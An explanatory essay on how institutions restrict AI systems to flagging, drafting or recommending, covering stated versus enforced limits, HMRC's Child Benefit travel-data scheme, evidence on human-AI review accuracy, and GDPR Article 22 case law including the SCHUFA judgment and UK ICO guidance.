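# Limiting AI systems in institutions to flagging, drafting or recommending, and enforcing those limits

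## What it means to give an AI system partial permission

Many institutions give an AI system partial permission, which means it may do only part of a job. It may flag cases, draft text or recommend an answer, while a judge, doctor or official remains responsible for the result. The institution needs to define what the system may do and what a person must do, and it needs some way to enforce that division. Words such as "support" and "assist" do not define the division well, because they cover very different amounts of control.

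### Four permissions in one benefits office

Imagine a benefits office that uses one system in four ways. The system marks some claims for a closer look. It writes letters to claimants. For certain claims it proposes an award, say £92 a week. And for the simplest claims it works out the award and pays it, with no caseworker involved. (The office and its figures are invented, here and below.)

The mark on a claim is a **flag**, an output that selects a case for human attention without stating what its outcome should be. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses flags in a system it describes in *Universal Credit Advances Model*. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The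 employee sees no risk rating and is not told that the model generated the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, so a referral is weaker evidence of fraud. If the employee saw the words "probable fraud, decline", the output would no longer be a flag, even though the model had not changed.

A **draft** is text or another work product that has no effect until a person adopts it. For example, a letter in a caseworker's queue is a draft until she signs it. It then becomes the office's letter, and she is accountable for it.

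The proposed £92 is a **recommendation**, an output that proposes a particular outcome for a case. It goes to a reviewer, the person who must accept, change or reject an output before it takes effect. One screen often combines several permissions. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system for student support enquiries that sorts each message into a category, recommends a priority, drafts a reply and suggests which service should take the case. The member of staff then chooses "approve", "edit" or "refer". Someone who clicks "approve" because the reply reads well has also accepted the recommended priority.

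A **decision** is the step that fixes the outcome of a case for the institution and the person affected, whether or not it involves AI. In the imaginary office, the system makes a decision whenever it pays a simple claim itself. (Data protection law has its own test of what counts as a decision, which can give a different answer.) Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, told Parliament in July 2025 that the department does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). In February 2026 he said that it uses automated decision-making "in some areas" and tells customers how to ask for a human review (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). Both statements can be true, because a program that applies fixed rules can make a decision without AI.

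The same point applies to the advances model. The department states that people make all payment decisions. Yet it also reports that high-risk requests which an employee goes on to approve take a median of one day longer to pay than requests "approved automatically". The department's statement therefore holds only for requests that reach an employee. Automatic approvals are decisions too, whichever program makes them, and an office that describes only how it handles flagged requests leaves out some of its cases.

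### Where each permission falls in a task

The standard way to divide a task between people and automation comes from human-factors research, the study of how people operate machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, or not at all. They thought the choice was important because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

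Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had earlier offered a single scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. They meant it to counter what O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* describes as a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. A single scale suits the benefits office badly, because a number from one to ten would hide the fact that its letter-writing system writes all of the letters but sends none of them.

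| Permission | In the benefits office | How far the system goes | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Marks a claim for a closer look | Gathers and analyses information | Choosing the outcome and carrying it out |
| Draft | Writes a letter | Prepares an action without carrying it out | Adopting, changing or discarding the text |
| Recommendation | Proposes an award | Proposes an action | Accepting the proposed outcome or choosing another |
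| Decision | Pays a claim itself | Chooses the action and, here, carries it out | Nothing before the payment |

Drafts are the hardest to place on the scale. If a caseworker has already refused a claim and asks the system to write the refusal letter, the system is only preparing the fourth stage. If the system writes the refusal before anyone has considered the claim, the letter contains a recommendation, and the caseworker who receives it is reviewing a proposed outcome as well as the wording. The office therefore needs to know when in the process the system writes the draft.

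One party can also make a decision and another carry it out. When a caseworker sets an award and software transfers the money, the software works at the fourth stage and decides nothing. But if the software sets the award, it has made the decision, even if a clerk types in the payment.

A system that makes a recommendation has also carried out the earlier stages. To arrive at £92, it has to settle which documents matter and what they imply. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes that a suggested outcome often reflects intermediate steps and choices the system has already made. A reviewer who sees only the figure can reject it but has little basis for doing so. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes that the institution should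 presume the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly. This is a proposal about good practice, not a reading of the law, but it is consistent with the four stages, because someone who always accepts the system's choice of action is in effect only carrying it out.

### Which cases, which staff, how many, how long

Even a correctly labelled permission leaves much unspecified. "The system may flag claims" doesn't specify which claims, how many, who handles them, when the permission ends or whether the office can undo the effects. A British audit shows how much these details matter. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and it used Home Office travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC selected them by matching records, which needed no AI, but an AI flag would raise the same questions.

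The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the scheme's 2024 pilot and two later rollouts. The cases involved claimants who, according to travel data, had been outside the UK for more than 12 weeks. The data covered the previous 12 months in the pilot but five years in the first rollout, which began in August 2025. HMRC had not planned this expansion of the permission and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

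The staff also changed between the pilot and the rollout. In the pilot, experienced compliance officers checked payroll records for signs of a continuing UK job before HMRC opened an enquiry, which removed 12% of the matches. Experienced staff were not available for the rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers, judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The output was still called a flag, but the people receiving it could no longer do the early payroll check that had made it safe enough to use.

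The pilot produced 3,656 enquiries and the first rollout 23,794. When HMRC started again in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. Such a cap limits how many people a mistake can reach before somebody notices, though it doesn't make any single flag more accurate. An end date also limits a mistake's reach by restricting how long the system runs. The pilot ran from March to December 2024, after which HMRC had to present its results to a cross-government board before a wider rollout.

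Reversibility is harder to define, because an office can often undo its own action without undoing the consequences. HMRC could restart a payment it had stopped, and it told the auditors that by mid-November 2025 it had automatically done so for around 40% of eligible claimants, though it could not give them an average reinstatement time. Some claimants had meanwhile told the press about the financial and emotional effects of suddenly losing the income. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. Similarly, an office can correct a letter it sent wrongly, but the claimant has already read the original.

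### Stated limits and enforced limits

Suppose the benefits office wants its system to write letters but never send them. It can write "do not send letters" in the system's settings or the staff handbook. This is a **stated limit**, a rule about what the system may do that exists only in a policy, contract or instruction. Or the office can run the system from an account that cannot send anything. This is an **enforced limit**, a rule that holds because the system, or the staff using it, cannot break it unnoticed and without consequence. The account enforces the limit because a program's credential (the account, key or token it runs under) determines what it can do in other systems.

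On an ordinary day the two offices look identical, with letters collecting in a queue and people sending them. But if the system misreads its instruction, or a hurried employee asks it to clear the backlog, it sends the letters in one office, while in the other its attempt to send them fails.

Enforcement doesn't have to make a breach impossible. A log that nobody reads does not meet the definition, but one that a supervisor reads every morning does, provided that anyone who breaks the rule faces consequences. The supervisor will still find the letter only after it has gone. Policies tend to mix stated and enforced limits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* forbids users to try to reach the chatbot DeepSeek on departmental devices, which on its own is a stated limit. Under the same policy, online AI tools may be blocked by default, and a user with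 a business need can ask for one to be unblocked. The block is an enforced limit as long as it works and someone examines those requests.

Who can change a limit matters as much as the limit itself. If the people bound by a limit can easily remove it, it is only a stated limit, even if they have always followed it. HMRC's payroll check had protected claimants during the pilot, but the National Audit Office found that operations, analysis and policy staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to remove it from the start of the process. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and HMRC had no duty to notify the board that had approved the data sharing.

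### Three hard cases

In the pilot and the first rollout, HMRC suspended Child Benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked the claimant for evidence of UK residence. The match was nominally a flag, since it left open whether the claimant was entitled to the benefit. But after the payroll check was removed from the start of the process, the remaining checks covered only whether the claimant had died, had stopped receiving the benefit or was already under another enquiry, not where they lived. The auditors estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases it investigated in the first rollout as ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out because of payroll evidence.

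The match flagged doubt about whether a family was entitled to the benefit, but the suspension went further and decided whether the family would be paid that week. HMRC could reply that a suspension is provisional, that the law gives it discretion to act when eligibility is in doubt, and that 61% of the pilot's enquiries had ended in a finding of ineligibility. Those points bear on whether the suspension was justified, but they don't make it a flag. One way to sort such cases is to ask what happens to the person if nobody opens the file for a month. In the first rollout, the family went without the money. In the second, the family was still being paid, because HMRC gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before it suspended anything. Changing the order of those two steps made the same match much closer to a true flag.

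An AI system whose letters go out unless someone objects is doing more than drafting, because the letters take effect without anyone adopting them. Suppose the benefits office queues 200 letters each evening and at nine the next morning sends every one that nobody has stopped. A caseworker has time to open 30. If each letter needed approval, at most 30 would go out. Under this rule all 200 can, including 170 that nobody has read. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder gives separate levels to a computer that acts if a person approves and a computer that acts unless a person stops it. When the person is too busy to respond, only the second computer acts.

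The caseworker has perhaps adopted the 30 letters she opened and left alone. But if the office records only objections, its records don't distinguish the letters she considered from those she never saw. What the system has done then depends on the letter. If the letter asks for a missing payslip, the system has acted without settling the claim, but if it refuses the claim, the claim is decided when the deadline passes.

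Suppose a system ranks 400 claims each morning by their risk of error, and staff have time to read only the top ten. The ranking works as a flag for those ten. Its effect on the other 390 depends on a rule that may not appear anywhere in the software. If the office pays unread claims automatically, the ranking determines who gets paid without a check. If unread claims wait, the ranking determines who waits, and a claim that ranks low every morning may wait indefinitely, which is close to a refusal for someone with no other income. The University of Kent similarly observes that tools institutions describe as "support" can influence the result by determining which cases receive attention first.

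Ranking can still be useful. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that predicts which claimants' messages may indicate a risk of harm, so that case managers can answer those sooner. Adding such flags by hand used to take more than 24 hours. Some lists also don't need a cutoff. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes another British government system, which reads incoming post and gives trained staff a daily list of all the customers it identifies as potentially vulnerable. In the imaginary office, the staffing budget set the cutoff at ten claims a day. If two caseworkers leave and the cutoff drops to five, five more claims a day fall under whatever rule governs the unread ones, even though nobody has changed the system.

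## Why institutions keep the final decision for people, and the objections

Keeping the final decision for a person adds expense and delay. The imaginary benefits office pays a caseworker to approve awards that its system could pay by itself, and claimants wait while she does so. Institutions give four reasons for accepting this: the law assigns the decision to a particular office, someone has to answer for the outcome, a person will catch the system's mistakes, and a wrong draft does less damage than a wrong act. One policy may cite all four, but they rest on different premises, and some hold up better than others once a system does the task better than the people who check it.

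### Authority

A statute or regulation often gives the power to decide to the holder of a named office, such as a judge or a benefits officer. The holder may not hand that power to anyone else unless the law allows it. An AI system does not hold the office, so it may not decide. This is true however good the system is, just as a retired judge cannot give judgment in a case even if she understands it better than the judge who is hearing it.

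But an institution can formally satisfy this argument by having a person sign off on decisions, even if that person has little control over them. American aviation rules make the pilot in command the "final authority" on the operation of an aircraft. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, contrasts that rule with the design of Airbus airliners, whose automated controls normally prevail over the pilot's actions. The pilot keeps legal authority over an aircraft even though its computers have much of the control. Kaczmarczyk (2026), in *Iluzja kontroli*, finds the same gap in how institutions apply EU law and calls it an illusion of control, in which a person passively authorises the system's outputs without any real ability to question or change them.

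Sometimes people who appear to oversee an algorithm have no authority over its use. In 2020 Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

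A defender of the argument can accept all of this. If the officeholder cannot refuse, the institution has already broken the rule it claims to follow, and the remedy is to restore her power to do so. A harder objection to answer is that lawmakers can reassign a power whenever they like, and the Department for Work and Pensions already uses automated decision-making in some areas. The argument therefore gives no permanent reason to keep people in charge. It does show that the change must come from lawmakers, and that buying better software does not entitle an office to reassign a power that Parliament gave to an officeholder.

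### Accountability

When an outcome is wrong, the person it affects needs someone who can explain it, correct it and, if necessary, face a penalty. Because a program cannot face a penalty, the institution gives the final decision to a person and makes her responsible for the outcome.

Making a person answer for an outcome only works if that person also had control over it. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she could barely influence. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

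One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the designers had given them the wrong information, and the plant's managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

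Something similar happened in Arizona in 2018, when a Volvo driven by Uber's software killed a pedestrian. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it, did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been looking at a screen, but her job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help and to take over at the last moment, which people do badly.

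An office can create the same arrangement through paperwork. The caseworker in the previous section, who has 200 letters in her queue and time to open 30, may find her name on all of them. Fear of blame can also affect her decisions before anything goes wrong. The EDPS observes that operators may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. If the office punishes a mistaken override more heavily than a mistaken approval, holding her accountable makes her less likely to catch errors.

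Elish's evidence consists of a few well-known accidents, and it concerns press coverage and public perception more than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators mostly escaped blame. They could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Investigating the whole system before assigning blame can therefore prevent a crumple zone.

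Elish still thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot be accountable to society in the same way. But her cases undermine the assumption that the accountable person must be the last one in the process. A caseworker can answer for a claim she had time to read. Her manager has to answer for the size of the queue, and whoever configured the system has to answer for how it calculates awards. No senior official was responsible for the whole of HMRC's travel-data scheme, and adding another reviewer at the end of the process would not have changed that.

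### Error

The most common practical argument for human review is that the system will sometimes be wrong, and that a reviewer can recognize its errors and will override them. The argument also assumes, though institutions seldom say so, that the reviewer will not override too many correct answers.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that promising oversight makes a faulty or controversial tool look safe enough to adopt, and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility by blaming the person in charge. Without such a policy, an office would at least have to defend the tool itself. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)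 reports a more mundane difficulty he raised about bans on Gmail accounts, which is that the overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof from the reviewer to the institution. The institution would first have to justify using the tool for a given decision at all, and then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Because that justification comes first, an agency could not excuse an unsuitable tool by promising that somebody will check it.

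Arithmetic supports part of his case. Suppose the benefits office's reviewer corrects 60% of the system's wrong awards but also spoils 4% of the right ones. (These rates are invented.) If the system gets 200 claims in 1,000 wrong, she corrects 120 and spoils 32, and the number of wrong awards falls from 200 to 112. Now the office buys a better system that gets only 50 wrong. She corrects 30 and spoils 38, so the total rises from 50 to 58, although she is exactly as careful as before. In general, review reduces errors only when

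e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and s is the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. As e falls, the reviewer has fewer errors to find and more correct answers to damage. The real position may be worse than the formula suggests if the errors that remain in a better system are also harder to spot.

### Do people and AI together beat either alone?

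*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

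The average combines two opposite effects. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 over the better of the two. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One research team found both effects using the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This hypothesis would explain why review tends to fail when the system is stronger. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how most institutions arrange a review.

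Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The studies also differ a great deal. Still, the new analysis gives no sign that stronger systems have closed the gap.

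Medicine has the most detailed trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than those without it (a median of 76% versus 74%), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not automatically outperform the model.

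Changing how clinicians and AI work together seems to improve accuracy. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when clinicians used conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted score, so on these figures the process brought clinicians roughly level with the AI but not above it.

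Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used real requests for specialist advice instead of textbook cases. In the randomised part, 101 physicians wrote management plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average and often left out valuable recommendations it had made. If they had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the AI's. The physicians evidently still had something to add, but they missed much of the benefit the AI could have given them.

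The strongest reply to Green comes from a study in which reviewers did catch errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at an AI system's answer and its sources, and then answer again. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Physicians had been right and the system wrong in 48 instances, and they kept their right answer in 31 of them.

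So the physicians did not defer blindly, but about a third of the time, a physician who had been right gave up the correct answer after seeing the system's. Conditions were also favourable, since each physician had committed to an answer before seeing the system's, which a busy caseworker seldom does. The published shares imply that the system was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians judged its sources. This is a rough comparison, but the system may have done slightly better alone than the physicians did with its help. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, come later.

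So there is good evidence that a reviewer can improve some systems at some tasks, but she won't improve every system. She helps most when she is better at the task than the system or has information it lacks. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although their analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. In the benefits office, the caseworker might phone a claimant about a missing document while the system does the calculations.

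### Reversibility and the cost of waiting

The argument from reversibility holds even if the reviewer isn't especially good. The office can delete a wrong draft, but a wrong payment or refusal starts to have effects at once, and some of them are permanent. If the office holds every output until a person releases it, a mistake that somebody notices before then does very little harm.

But this assumes that waiting does very little harm too. Suppose that, in the earlier example, review adds five days to each of the 1,000 claims, or 5,000 days in total. Review then leads to 88 fewer wrong awards with the weaker system, but eight more with the stronger one. Holding the stronger system back therefore harms claimants, and the office may not notice, because nobody complains about a correct award that was delayed by five days.

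Wu and colleagues estimated the harm of inaction in medicine by including an imaginary adviser who recommended doing nothing in every case. That advice carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the individual AI systems. Most of the systems' severe errors were also omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. For these patients, following even the weakest system was safer on average than never reading its advice. The comparison overstates the danger of an ordinary delay, since a day in a queue is much less dangerous than no treatment, and the specialists were rating potential harm on paper. Still, institutions can't assume that it is harmless to do nothing until someone approves.

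A defender can reply that the argument allows the delay to vary with how hard an action is to undo. An office might let the system pay awards at once and hold only refusals, because the office can later recover an overpayment, whereas a claimant who wrongly gets nothing may fall behind on rent. Recovering money can also cause hardship, so the office would have to check how it affects people. HMRC made a similar adjustment when it began asking for evidence before suspending Child Benefit, which kept the check but moved the cost of waiting from the family to the department.

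### If the system is more accurate than its reviewers

An institution should be slow to assume that its system is more accurate than human reviewers. The medical studies mostly use written cases with answers that experts have agreed on, whereas a benefits office may never learn whether a claimant it refused was entitled. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested also did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice. Green's burden of proof therefore applies here too, and an office that wants to remove human review because its system is more accurate should show that this is true for the claims it handles.

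The argument from authority holds even if an AI system can decide more accurately than an official, because it does not depend on accuracy. To satisfy this argument, an enforced limit must prevent the system's credential from recording an outcome and let the officeholder reject the system's recommendation without asking anyone's permission. If the system cannot issue a refusal but the official must issue every refusal it recommends, whoever configured the software still makes the decision.

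Accountability is also still a reason to limit AI systems, but it doesn't require a caseworker to approve every claim. One person can answer for a whole class of automatic payments if that person can inspect and correct them and stop the system. The limit has to match each person's responsibility to what they control. This means recording what each reviewer saw, how long she had and who set her workload, because without those records an approval step mainly serves to give the institution someone to blame.

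The argument from error does not justify reviewing every case. If reviewers make the results worse on average, sending them every case adds both mistakes and delay. They may still do better on some kinds of claim, such as those with unusual documents, and the limit should require review of those claims. To identify them, the office has to test the system alone, the reviewers alone and the two together, and repeat the tests when it changes the system.

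The argument from reversibility still holds in part, because an average accuracy rate doesn't show whether the same mistake is repeated across many cases. A single system can make the same mistake on every similar claim in one night, whereas two hundred caseworkers make different mistakes and some of them will notice one another's. The system may still make fewer mistakes over a year, but the office has less time to discover a problem before it affects thousands of people. A limit based on this argument would cap how many cases the system can settle in a day and hold the actions that are hardest to undo for human review. It would also need a deadline for the reviewer and a rule for what happens when she misses it. The rule might be to keep a refusal on hold but release an urgent payment.

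## When a recommendation legally counts as a decision

A court can treat an AI system's output as a decision even if the institution calls it a recommendation and has a person approve it. The institution may then owe the affected person an explanation or a human review, and in the EU it may have acted unlawfully by using the system at all. Lawmakers and officials in the EU, the UK, California and the US federal government distinguish advice from decisions differently. Some of their tests depend mainly on what the reviewer did and others on how much the output contributed to the result, so the same approval can be sufficient in one jurisdiction but not in another.

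### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to face a "decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her work performance or her ability to pay. The article applies only if the decision has legal effects on the person or "similarly significantly affects" her. (The EU's AI Act has its own exemptions for systems in a limited role.)

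An institution may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

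Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person at the end of the process seems to be an easy way to avoid the article. The leading case on it concerned a company that had left the last step to someone else.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely consumers are to pay. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts her behaviour from how that group has behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made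 the decisions.

OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision when the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU answered yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

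The judges applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's score clearly came from automated processing. Its effect on OQ depended on what lenders did with it, and the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is too low. They concluded that a score which "plays a determining role" in granting credit is itself a decision.

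SCHUFA argued that its score was only preparation and that the bank made the decision later. The CJEU rejected this because it would have left a gap in OQ's protection. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but if it had made no decision, it would not owe her the explanation that Article 22 decisions require. The bank might owe her that explanation, but it generally couldn't give one because it lacked the information. Under SCHUFA's argument, companies could avoid the rules by dividing the work between them.

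The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A company that calculates such scores must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them.

SCHUFA's credit score legally counted as a decision because lenders refused nearly everyone who scored badly. A credit score doesn't propose an outcome, so in the benefits office it would count as less than a recommendation.

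The judgment doesn't settle how much reliance is enough. The judges used both "draw strongly", which could mean giving a score a lot of weight among other factors, and "a determining role", which suggests that the score settled the matter. The judgment also leaves unclear how far its reasoning applies within a single organisation, because the judges stressed that three parties were involved. An employer that builds its own scoring system can find out how it works, so the gap between SCHUFA and the bank doesn't arise in the same form. A worker could argue that he loses the same explanation if his manager signs whatever the system proposes. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), restated the test in June 2026 and still referred to a third party whose actions the profile guides.

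### Proof in the individual case

German courts soon disagreed about what a claimant has to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a May 2024 judgment in which the regional court in Leipzig ruled that an abstract risk of determining influence was enough, regardless of what a particular bank did with a particular score. The court prohibited the automated calculation and forwarding of scores, and SCHUFA said it would appeal.

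Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich have since rejected that reading. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) concerned a man whom a credit agency had reported to three lenders as a "very critical risk", with a 1.93% or 3.92% probability of payment. He argued that, in practice, people with bad scores don't get credit. The judges accepted that a bad score often makes a contract unlikely, but not that the score had determined his refusals. One bank refused him an overdraft, but the agency had also told it about two payment defaults and an entry in the register of debtors, which would normally be reason enough to refuse. According to the agency's uncontested account, another lender refused him a property loan without having received a score.

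The judges put the burden of proof on the claimant. They didn't require the agency to explain the lenders' decisions, because it knew no more about them than the claimant did. They also argued that an agency can never rule out the abstract risk that some customer will rely too heavily on a score, so the Leipzig reading would make the CJEU's condition almost meaningless.

OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) followed three weeks later. This claimant hadn't identified a single refusal in which the score was decisive, and the judges held that national courts must examine reliance case by case. In their view, it matters whether the person deciding still exercises a choice, or whether anything besides the score influences her. A lender can satisfy this test more easily than the CJEU's wording, because it can look at an applicant's income and still draw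 strongly on the score. In both orders, the judges gave notice that they intended to dismiss an appeal, so neither is a final judgment.

The appeal courts have the better argument on the wording. The CJEU made strong reliance a condition, and it had a finding of fact that the condition was met. But the appeal courts' approach leaves claimants in a weak position, because the lender holds the evidence. OLG Nürnberg pointed out that Article 22 also binds lenders, so claimants can pursue them instead. However, pursuing the lender partly brings back the problem the CJEU was trying to solve, since the lender usually can't explain the score.

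The Nuremberg judges also described what a reviewer has to do. A reviewer who merely adopts the system's recommendation is only formally involved. She must actually make the final decision, be able to depart from the output, and have the information and competence to take responsibility for it. However, she may limit her review to picking out implausible results. This standard is low enough that a caseworker who skims a list and stops only the obvious mistakes might meet it.

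The same judges require a more serious effect. They count a refused contract only if it concerns an important area of the person's life and the person can't get the service elsewhere, even on much worse terms. Some disputes that have reached the CJEU might fail that test. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes one in which a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

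### A rejection within a minute

A regulator can sometimes get evidence that a private claimant lacks. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled on a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. According to datenschutz-notizen, the supplier confirmed a consumer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection.

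The authority held that KSV1870 had made an automated decision, because the supplier had relied on its score as a decisive criterion. None of the exceptions applied, since KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from scoring the consumer for automated decisions unless the consumer consents.

The supplier's rejection was also an automated decision, but the authority accepted that it was necessary for entering into a contract, so Article 22 prohibited only the agency's decision. The authority reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency. According to noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented the complainant, both must now explain their decisions comprehensibly.

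This outcome fits the German appeal courts' approach because the authority had proof of what happened in the individual case. The case would have been harder if an employee of the supplier had looked at the score for two minutes before rejecting the application.

### The UK's "no meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, published draft guidance on the new rules.

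The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five criteria for meaningful involvement ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks; and
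- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office wants a person to check every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because some decisions then go out unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement.

The involvement must also come before the institution applies the decision to anyone. Take the benefits office that sends 200 letters every morning unless somebody stops them. If those letters are refusals, the 170 that nobody read would fail the test, however competent the caseworker is. Letting claimants complain afterwards would not change that.

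The draft's employment discipline example is more lenient toward institutions. A clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, without specifying how long the review took or whether the manager spoke to the employee.

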